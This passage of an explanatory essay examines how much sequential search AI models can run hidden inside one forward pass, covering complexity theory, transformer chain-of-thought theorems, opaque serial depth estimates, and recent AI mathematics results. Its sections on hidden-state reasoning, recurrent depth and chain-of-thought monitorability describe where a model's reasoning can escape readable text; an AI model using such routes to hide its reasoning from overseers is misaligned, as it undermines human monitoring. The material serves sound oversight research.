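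An approximate plan may need much less time. *Solving h horizon stationary markov decision problems* gives a method for planning H moves whose running time grows only with log H, provided a result within some ε of the best is acceptable. Such savings are easiest to see when later costs matter less. If each move into the future reduces a cost's weight by 10%, a cost 100 moves ahead has less than 0.003% of its original weight, and the planner can ignore almost everything beyond that.

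Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis assumed that the planner has a table of every situation, but real planners rarely do. In classical planning, a standard model in AI, the planner has a list of facts that can be true or false, and rules for how actions change them. With 100 facts there are 2¹⁰⁰ situations, or about 10³⁰. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. That makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and probably far harder than anything in P.

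Even so, the main obstacle to classical planning is the amount of work, not serial depth. The doubling trick still works, and 100 doublings cover every plan that doesn't repeat a situation. But each doubling would have to consider every combination of start, midpoint and end, and there are about 2³⁰⁰ of them.

A long plan can also come from a shallow computation. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves with 64 discs, but anyone can work out any move without knowing the moves before it. On move 48, for example, the fifth-smallest disc moves, because 48 is divisible by 2 four times. A thousand people could therefore each write out a different part of the plan at the same time.

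### Enormous searches that need few rounds

The bandersnatch company's competitors don't have its algorithm at first, so they have to search all 2^(n/150) possible designs for an n-word specification. For a 15,000-word specification, that is 2¹⁰⁰ designs. At one design per microsecond, the search would take about 10¹⁶ years.

But the tests are independent, like the sets of Rubik's Cube positions, so with one processor per design they could all run at once. A knockout tournament of 100 rounds would then find the best design, so the competitors' hopeless search is shallow. The company's algorithm goes straight from specification to design with vastly less work, but it seems to need a long chain of steps.

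If a program can check answers to a question quickly, a brute-force search for one may be large, but it needs few sequential steps. When an answer consists of k yes-or-no choices, there are 2ᵏ candidates, and the depth of the search (the number of steps that must happen one after another) is roughly the depth of one check plus k. Each extra choice doubles the total work but adds only one step to the depth. Forty choices give about a trillion candidates, which a million processors could check in batches, but nobody could build enough processors to search 100 choices this way.

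Circuits allow the same trade. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) note in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a circuit can store the right output for every n-bit input in a lookup table. The circuit's depth is only about n, but its size is exponential in n. They therefore count only polynomial-size circuits when they measure the depth of a neural network's computation.

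Checking a single candidate can also take many steps in sequence. An engineer may have to simulate ten years of wear on a bracket, one load after another, and a drug trial may have to follow patients for five years. Testing more candidates in parallel doesn't shorten the trial.

### Searches that learn from earlier results

Brute force takes so many tests that people usually let the results of earlier tests guide later ones. Computer scientists call this adaptive search, and it makes many searches sequential. How sequential they are depends on how many tests the searcher can run at once.

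Suppose someone wants to find an entry in a sorted list of a million. Checking the middle entry shows which half contains the target, so one probe per round finds it in 20 rounds. With 999 probes per round, the search takes only two rounds. The first round checks entries 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 999,000, which narrows the search to a block of at most 1,000 entries, and the second finds the target in that block.

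| Probes per round | Rounds | Total probes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

Searching in fewer rounds takes more probes, but the options in the middle of the table save many rounds for relatively few extra probes. The chemist looking for a glue's melting point needed ten tests in sequence with a single oven. With 31 ovens, two rounds would be enough, because each round divides the remaining range into 32 parts, and 32 × 32 is 1,024.

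Some searches can't be reduced to a few rounds as easily. Computer scientists have studied this in detail for problems with diminishing returns, which they call submodular. For example, a city might want to choose sites for air-quality monitors, where each new monitor adds less information than it would have if there were fewer already. The obvious method picks the best site, works out how much each remaining site would now add, picks the next, and so on. It guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, but choosing sites for 10,000 monitors takes 10,000 rounds.

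*An Optimal Approximation for Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2018) describes an algorithm's adaptivity as the number of sequential rounds it needs when each round can include polynomially many evaluations in parallel. Earlier methods with nearly the 63% guarantee needed a number of rounds proportional to n, the number of possible sites. *Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time* (Ene and Nguyễn, 2018) gives an algorithm that comes within ε of 63% in a number of rounds proportional to (ln n)/ε². For a million sites, ln n is about 14, so with ε at 0.1 the formula gives about 1,400 rounds, times some constant.

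Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer had already proved that any algorithm needs on the order of log n / log log n rounds even to guarantee a fraction 1/log n of the best value, as *A polynomial lower bound on adaptive complexity of submodular maximization* (2020) reports. For a million sites, ignoring constants, that is about five rounds to guarantee 7% of the best value.

The requirement is much stronger for finding the lowest value of such a function. *A Polynomial Lower Bound on the Number of Rounds* (2021) proves that the number of rounds must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. The proof builds on Balkanski and Singer's framework, in which the n items are randomly divided into ordered groups hidden from the algorithm. Until the algorithm has found the early groups, its measurements reveal almost nothing about the later ones, and there are far too many possible divisions for it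 to guess ahead, so it has to find the groups in successive rounds.

Unlike the belief that P-complete problems are inherently sequential, these results don't depend on an unproved assumption. Researchers can prove them because the algorithm's only information about the function comes from querying its values. A program that has the function's formula may find a shortcut. Chemists testing new compounds usually have no such formula, so their work is closer to the setting of these theorems than most mathematics is.

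### A long computation with nothing to search for

Some computations have great serial depth but involve no search. In 1996, the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described "time-lock puzzles", which keep a message secret until a computer has worked for roughly a chosen length of time. The sender multiplies two large secret primes to get N. To find the key, the recipient squares a starting number, keeps the remainder after dividing by N, and does the same to each new remainder until they have done t squarings.

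Suppose the primes are 23 and 47, so that N is 1,081, and t is 10. Starting from 2, the recipient gets 4, 16, 256, 676, 794, 213, 1,048, 8, 64 and finally 853. The sender can take a shortcut. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2¹⁰²⁴, and Euler's theorem lets anyone who knows the primes subtract 22 × 46 = 1,012 from the exponent without changing the remainder. That leaves 2¹², or 4,096, whose remainder is also 853.

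If the primes are large enough, the recipient can't work them out, and nobody knows another way to skip the squarings, though nobody has proved that there isn't one. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle with nearly 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing, and extra computers would have been of little use to him.

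The recipient's computer compares no alternatives, predicts no consequences and has no goal. An oracle may therefore take a trillion dependent steps to reach an answer without planning anything.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that many important problems in machine learning need more serial computation, and that extra parallel computation can't replace it. In an easy sudoku, for example, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, and the paper says no algorithm can shortcut the process. This is true only if we exclude brute force, because there are about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed sudoku grids, and that many processors could each compare one grid with the clues. The paper acknowledges in general that processors can be traded for time in this way but counts it as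 inefficient, which is reasonable for real hardware.

"The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" proposes that four kinds of problem are inherently sequential: predicting cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules), simulating many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. The case is strongest for simulation, because some simulated systems can carry out any computation, so predicting them can be as hard as evaluating a circuit.

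Liu and colleagues' argument about mathematics is weaker. A school word problem has a graph of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and they compare solving it to evaluating a circuit of arithmetic operations, which is P-complete. But a problem can be P-complete in general even if the cases people meet are shallow. Greenlaw and colleagues note that arithmetic circuits without division have a shallow solution if their "degree" is low. An input has degree 1, a sum has the higher of its two parts' degrees, and a product has the total of its two parts' degrees.

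Suppose each line of a word problem either adds a given number to the previous result or multiplies that result by a given number. The polynomial degree of the result then rises by at most 1 per line, which is low enough for a shallow method even if the working is very long. In a time-lock puzzle, each squaring doubles the degree, so 100 squarings give a degree of 2¹⁰⁰. In advanced mathematics, the hard part is usually finding the right calculation, and we can't determine how sequential that search is from a comparison with circuit evaluation.

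For decisions, Liu and colleagues prove that any shallow method for choosing moves does arbitrarily badly in some games, assuming that P-complete problems are inherently sequential. In these games, the player sees a logic circuit with its inputs and a separate chain of k gates that all output 1. The player's first move commits them to the circuit or the chain, and they then pick gates from it. If every gate they pick outputs 1, their reward is the depth of the deepest one. Otherwise they get nothing. A good first move therefore depends on how deep in the circuit a gate can be and still output 1. Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that even estimating this depth roughly is P-complete.

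Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that planning without chance is shallow when the planner is given a table of every situation. The theorem doesn't contradict this, although the game also involves no chance, because the game's table would be too large to write out. A situation in the game is a set of chosen gates, and a circuit with 100 gates has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets. Real plans are more like the game in this respect, because nobody can list every situation a company might face.

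Still, Liu and colleagues designed the game to contain a hard circuit problem, so the result shows that some decisions are inherently sequential but not how many. They conjecture that such decisions are common, but they also describe ways around the theorem. A long sequential training run might discover a good policy that is then quick to use, like the cat that Yudkowsky thought could catch mice without searching, and some users may accept rare but terrible decisions.

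Liu and colleagues acknowledge limits to their hypothesis. Their theoretical arguments concern the worst case, and a parallel method may handle most of the cases that occur in practice. An approximate answer may be good enough and take far fewer sequential steps to compute. For problems harder than those in P, the exponential amount of work may be a bigger obstacle than serial depth. This last limit matters greatly for oracles, because many design problems and searches for proofs seem to have answers that we can check quickly but know no polynomial-time way to find.

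### From worst cases to real questions

All these classes describe families of questions whose inputs can grow without limit, but "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" is a single question. Either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly in a single step, although we don't know which. If a proof exists, some program can print that too. Complexity theory can therefore give us reason to doubt that any shallow method works for all questions of some type, but it can't establish that one particular question needs a long chain of steps. Bennett's logical depth applies to single answers, but we can rarely calculate it.

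It also matters whether we want one particular answer or any answer that works. Suppose a host goes through an alphabetical list of possible dinner guests and adds each person who hasn't quarrelled with anyone already chosen. Whether Zoe is invited may depend on every earlier decision, and Stephen Cook proved that deciding whether she is invited is P-complete. Greenlaw and colleagues proved that even estimating the size of the party very roughly is just as hard. But if the host will accept any group without quarrels to which no one else can be added without causing one, shallow algorithms can find such a group. Someone who asks an oracle for a lighter bracket is better placed than the first host, since any bracket that is light and strong enough will do.

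Formal proofs can be checked in parallel. Given a proof of 10,000 lines, 10,000 processors can each check that one line follows from earlier ones. A brute-force search can also check every candidate proof up to a certain length at once, so it is shallow, though impossibly large for any interesting theorem. Mathematicians avoid most of that work by proving smaller results and using them to decide what to try next, which makes their search adaptive. Nobody has proved how few rounds this could take if thousands of mathematicians, or copies of an AI, worked on different lemmas at once.

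For designs that need physical tests, engineers can often choose how sequential to make the search. If each round of tests takes a month, they might test one prototype a month for 20 months, or pay for many more prototypes and finish in two months. Strategic plans offer less choice, because a company that wants to see how competitors respond to a price cut has to make the cut and wait.

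## How much sequential search fits inside a single answer

Some questions may need a long chain of dependent steps, and according to the third premise, the oracle has to run that chain itself. A language model's design determines how much of the chain it can run before it writes anything down.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or word fragments) and represents each one as a column of numbers, which every layer updates. Through an operation called attention, each layer can update a token's column using the columns of earlier tokens, but only as the previous layer left them. At token 500, layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed for token 400, but not what layer 40 computed for it. Intermediate results can move up through the layers and forward through the text, but they can't move back down. Only the token that the model writes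 at the end of each forward pass through the layers gets from the top layer to the bottom. So however long the reply is, a chain of steps that the model doesn't write out can't be longer than one forward pass.

### Theorems about written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, if its number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. TC⁰ contains the problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size and constant depth, built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. If TC⁰ is as small as most computer scientists believe, no such transformer can always tell whether one place is reachable from another in a large enough network of one-way streets.

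Their main theorem concerns transformers that write before they answer. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve after writing t(n) tokens. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

The left half means that if a simple computer called a Turing machine can solve a problem in t(n) steps, some transformer can solve it with about t(n) written tokens. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote on its tape and the direction it moved. To read a position on the tape, the transformer uses attention to look up the last token that changed that position. The right half means that a computer with roughly t(n) + log n units of memory can do anything the transformer can, because it can store the text and recompute each pass from scratch.

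Transformers of this kind can solve exactly the problems in P when they can write a polynomial number of tokens, including the P-complete problems that seem to have no shallow solution. They gain very little from only about log n tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If the model writes 20 tokens and each is a 0 or a 1, there are only about a million possible texts, so a shallow circuit can try them all at once and keep the one the model would have written. With 1,000 tokens there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, which is far too many to try.

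Li and colleagues prove a similar theorem about circuits. For any circuit with T gates, where T is polynomial in n, some transformer with a fixed number of layers computes the same output after writing roughly T tokens, one gate value at a time. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, the first gate reverses the 0, and the second gate ANDs the result with the 1. The model writes 1 for the first gate, reads it back, and writes 1 for the second. Each token passes through the same few layers, however deep the circuit is.

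These theorems rest on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's numbers grow slowly with the length of the text. They also use a slightly generalised version of a standard normalising step and an idealised form of attention, which averages evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores the current one. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, but they use a separate model for each input length and store the circuit's wiring diagram in the numbers that mark each token's position. Both groups construct the weights by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find such weights, whereas the limits on what transformers can compute hold under any training method.

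Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. In one, the model had to work out the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. Without written steps it was right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing, but with written steps it did well. To check that the steps weren't helping only by giving the model more to learn from during training, they trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. These models still failed at the shuffles.

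Another task was repeated squaring, as in the time-lock puzzles. A single-layer model could learn it by writing out the steps, while models that didn't write out steps struggled. But the divisor was a prime below 1,000 that appeared in the question, so a shortcut like the one the puzzle's sender uses was available in principle. The failures therefore show only that the models didn't learn a shortcut.

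### Counting the steps in one pass

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we can't use them to work out how much a particular model can do in one pass. A model with 100 layers might well manage a chain of 50 steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed quantifying the limit with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can run without passing through a readable intermediate step.

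To calculate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the model as a circuit and mark some points as readable, such as chain-of-thought tokens. They then look for the longest path that doesn't cross a readable point. One unit of depth is one gate, which either combines two numbers (by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, for example) or applies a function to a single number. Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function. Researchers usually can't find that circuit, so the published figures are upper bounds.

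The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

- In the first layer there is only one input, so each neuron does one multiplication and one check for a negative value. The depth is 2.
- In the second layer, each neuron multiplies four inputs at the same time (1), adds the results in pairs (2) and checks for a negative value (1). The depth is 4.
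- The output multiplies four inputs (1) and adds the results in pairs (2). The depth is 3.

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 47 operations, but most of them run in parallel.

The same method gives upper bounds on depth for Gemma 3, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. The bound is 4,490 for the smallest model analysed, which has 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. So the largest model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 to the largest model's bound, because attention can add up numbers in a tree.

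A depth of 11,662 limits how long a hidden search can be, but a real search would probably be far shorter, because one step of reasoning can take many units of depth. Multiplying 5,000 numbers by weights and adding up the results takes 14 units, and a model may need many such sums just to work out which noun a pronoun refers to.

### Designs that remove the limit

The limit comes from how transformers generate text, and other designs may not have it. In the table, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens and D is the length of each token's column.

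| Design | Longest unreadable chain, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden states | L × (log T + log D) × number of reasoning steps |
| Model with an unreadable permanent memory | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network keeps a set of hidden numbers and updates them with each new token, so its longest chain grows with the text. Some newer designs, such as Mamba, look recurrent, but a program can regroup their updates like the terms of a long addition. Liu and colleagues therefore class Mamba with ordinary transformers as unable to solve inherently sequential problems in a single pass.

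Hidden-state reasoning is a bigger change. In COCONUT, a method developed at Meta, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer back into its first at each reasoning step instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps make the unreadable chain a thousand times longer. Each step can also pass much more information to the next than a token can. The smallest Gemma 3 model we have discussed chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so a token carries at most 18 bits. The model's column has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits.

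It isn't always obvious whether an intermediate step is readable. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and a mixture of possible tokens for each position. If it gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, it passes on 0.6 times the column for "cat" plus 0.4 times the column for "dog". *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) gives two upper bounds on the model's opaque serial depth. If these intermediate states are unreadable, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times.

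Engels and colleagues tested which figure fit better. They removed every token with a probability below 3% from the mixtures, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then ran it on 800 prompts from real conversations and looked at the tokens that remained. Most were guesses at the final word in that position or one nearby, which supports the lower figure. But they warn that a model trained differently, for example with a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, might use its mixtures in ways that are much harder to read.

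Even the higher figure may overstate how much sequential reasoning the model can do, because it counts the steps of all 48 revisions as one chain, and a shallower circuit might compute the same result. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model built on a constant-depth network can't solve some problems, even with infinitely many revisions.

### How deep current models are

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, working at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a stricter rule for deciding which steps are readable. A step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there by imitating existing material, its outputs are still limited to the tokens it learned that way, and developers haven't modified it to treat those tokens as another kind of data. By this rule, DiffusionGemma's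 mixtures are unreadable because they aren't tokens, even if researchers can often work out what they contain.

The rule is also lenient because it counts a chain of thought as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want developers to be able to calculate the depth before training a model. A low depth therefore shows that a long chain of steps has to pass through text, but that text may be unintelligible.

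They also count differently, by allowing a gate to apply any function to two 32-bit values. This gives the smallest Gemma 3 model a depth of 1,954 instead of 4,490, so we can't compare figures from the two methods directly. For a standard transformer with L layers, columns of length d and a text of S tokens, they estimate the depth as

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 100 layers, columns of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the length of the columns only raises this to 9,000, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 17,200.

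Developers have mostly made models bigger without making them much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) that reason in text. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. If that continues and training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double every three or four years.

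The measure can still be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each layer repeatedly rescales a set of just 16 numbers. These calculations use no learned parameters, so they can't contain a hidden search. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition.

Companies keep the depth of their most advanced models secret, which became a public issue when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fortune (2026) covered a report in The Information that Astra uses "recurrent depth", running some layers more than once before it writes a token. According to Fortune, this makes the model cheaper to run but leaves part of its reasoning out of the text. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of its current models' computation is "within a factor of two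 of GPT-4".

Repeating layers isn't necessarily worse than adding new ones. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that ordinary layers also add hidden computation before each token, and that repeating them doesn't by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. The important factors are how many times the layers run and whether they can read the results of later runs on earlier tokens. If they can, results can return to lower layers without passing through text, and the hidden chain can grow with every token.

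If Pachocki was counting such paths, his statement rules out a hidden chain of that kind. But he gave no figures, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design. Sheffield and colleagues also note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They cite OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models, though nobody outside the company knows whether depth is the reason.

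### What models do within the limit

A short search can fit within one pass. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. The program normally combines this network with a tree search, but they tested the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. They used puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker one couldn't. From the numbers inside the network, a simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead (the player's own next move, after the opponent's reply) with 92% accuracy. The network also used this information to choose its first move. Altering the numbers for the square where the later move would land often made it choose the wrong one.

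This is good evidence that the network looks ahead a few moves along one line of play, but it doesn't show that the network compares many lines, as a tree search would.

Also in 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without a tree search. Its training data were positions from 10 million games, scored by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It predicts a score for every legal move and plays the move with the best score. This is a search by our definition, but it looks only one move deep and can score all the moves at the same time. Like Yudkowsky's mouse-catching cat, the network benefits from deeper search done in advance, in this case by Stockfish.

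Language models have also become better at answering without written reasoning. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, tested them on competition mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of solving a problem that would take a typical entrant in a US school competition about three and a half minutes. Across successive models, that time had doubled roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

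Greenblatt also tested questions that require a model to combine facts it already knows, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which a certain person died. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions with two steps and 34% of those with three. Accuracy could fall this way even if the model had enough depth for a third step, because each extra fact is another chance to make a mistake. Still, each question needed only two or three dependent steps, so the results show that these models were far from running a long search without writing out their reasoning.

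Recent models do somewhat better on the mathematics problems when the question is repeated several times or followed by meaningless filler. In a 2022 experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a row of dots didn't help. The extra tokens give the model more columns to work with in parallel, and newer models may have learned to use them. But the extra tokens don't record any intermediate results, so they can't lengthen the chain of steps.

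It is hard to infer a model's limits from these tests. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model told to answer at once may not use its full ability, while training it for the test may teach it new skills. Even so, the time Greenblatt measured has doubled much faster than the depth of open-weight models. If the models he tested deepened about as fast as open-weight models, most of the improvement must have come from using the available depth better. A fixed depth limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, but models may still learn to do more within that limit.

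### The third premise restated

The third premise, stated more precisely for today's transformers, is that a single forward pass can fit a short search, or a wide one whose steps run in parallel, but a long sequential search must mostly pass through text. The largest Gemma 3 model can run a chain of up to about 117 million gates while writing 10,000 tokens, but it can't run more than 11,662 gates in a row without producing a readable token.

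That text can be the model's own chain of thought, so the search may still happen inside the oracle, but operators can read and interrupt it. The text may not show all the reasoning behind the answer.

This version of the premise depends on developers continuing to build models that reason in text. If reasoning in hidden states gives the same answers for less computation, developers have a financial reason to switch to it. With 1,000 reasoning steps in hidden states, a transformer the size of the largest Gemma 3 model could run a chain of more than 11 million gates before it wrote a word.

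## How AI systems have found long proofs and new designs

AI systems have now produced long proofs and new designs, so we can use real answers to test the first two premises, that valuable answers need search and that the search is sequential. Developers rarely report serial depth, but the duration of a run limits it. A model that writes 50 tokens a second can't write a chain of more than 1.8 million tokens in ten hours, however many copies run at once. The cost of a run roughly measures total work instead, because developers charge for every token that any copy writes.

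### Open problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran one of the best-documented trials on proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five language models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised, all of them unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that lets a computer check every step. The models had a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no hints.

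OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and it solved three more.

| Conjecture | Attempts that solved it | Hours per solution | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: how tightly numbers can be packed if no two subsets have the same sum | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 | $405 and $1,384 |
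| 74: how many colours certain nearly two-colourable networks need | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: how many primes divide the sums of pairs from a set | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: how many links force a network to contain every small tree | 1 of 3 | 20 | $363 |
| 571: how fast the number of links can grow if a network avoids a pattern | 1 of 3 | 41 | $617 |

These runs support the first premise. The model worked for hours with a checker available throughout, and it often failed, which would be unlikely if it were applying a learned heuristic.

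The evidence on the second premise is less direct. Astra could delegate work to other agents, and Adamczewski and Bloom don't report how often it did. But the solutions all cost between about $9 and $22 per hour of work. If Astra had used dozens of agents on some problems and one on others, the hourly cost would probably have varied much more. Astra therefore seems to have pursued one line of work, or a few in parallel, most of the time. Even so, another system might have reached the same proofs in fewer rounds.

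Repeated attempts are a parallel search. If each attempt at conjecture 548 had a one in three chance of success, ten simultaneous attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one proof and would take no longer than one attempt. Three attempts are far too few to estimate that chance. Repetition also had limits, since a total of 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures solved none of them.

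Some of those failures were due more to the model and the budget than to the difficulty of the problems. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The Lean requirement also makes the test harder, because a model may find a correct argument but use up its budget before it finishes translating the argument into Lean.

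### AlphaProof and explicit search

In Astra's case, the model determined where the search ran. In contrast, people designed the search in DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. A Lean proof in progress has a list of statements still to prove. A neural network suggests next steps and estimates how hard the remaining statements are, and a tree search extends the most promising partial proofs. Some steps split a statement into several smaller ones, all of which the program must prove but can work on at the same time.

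At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of about 600 contestants solved. People translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and Lean checked the proofs.

AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem. When tree search was not enough, it generated a huge number of variations on the problem, tried to prove them, and trained its network on the successes. It could try many variations at once, but each round of training started from the previous round's network. So much of the search could run in parallel, but it also had a sequential part that lasted for days.

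A year later, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. They wrote their solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, within the contestants' limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. The comparison is loose because the problems were different, but it suggests that the length of search needed for an Olympiad problem depends heavily on what the system has already learned.

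Researchers have since used formal search on open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report that George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems in a public Lean collection, and it resolved nine. Some of the nine were variants or parts of a problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously resolved.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

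OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, and that the average solution took as much computing as three hours of reasoning with its public models. If each family answers one of those problems, the success rate was about 9%. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve.

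The three-hour figure describes an amount of computing, not a limit on serial depth. One agent working for three hours uses about as much computing as 36 agents working for five minutes. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent, which would make the searches mostly sequential unless the agent itself ran several lines of reasoning at once. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised treating the claim as unverified until other people can use the model. OpenAI published the agents' reasoning for only ten problems and did not release the prompts or the computing time for each one.

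People may have supplied more than the prompt. The blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that the headline result, a partial advance on the Riemann hypothesis, was one of the few that took more than one prompt. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that for ten results announced in August, the model produced the arguments and people helped with the manuscripts and the Lean code. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that when the company tried an earlier model on ten unpublished research problems in February, people also suggested strategies for it to retry.

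The choice of problems matters too. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that after the August announcement, users got two older models to prove one of the ten results in an ordinary chat window. By then, the users knew that an AI model could solve the problem. OpenAI had found that out by trying many problems, which it could do in parallel. Willison (2026) points out that the company gave a cost of under $2,000 for each success but didn't say how much it had spent on failures.

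The October results are provisional. At release, only 127 of the solved problems came with Lean proofs. By late November, about 42% of the main results had them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after one day, because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some serious errors.

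The same model ran the longest single search for which OpenAI has given a time. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The model worked for about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalising and checking, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. At 50 tokens a second, a model could generate a chain of almost 16 million tokens in 88 hours, but the real chain could be much shorter if many agents worked at once.

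Those 88 hours also leave out years of published work by mathematicians, which had narrowed the search before the model began. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians were already closing in on a solution. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

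### Long proofs and long searches

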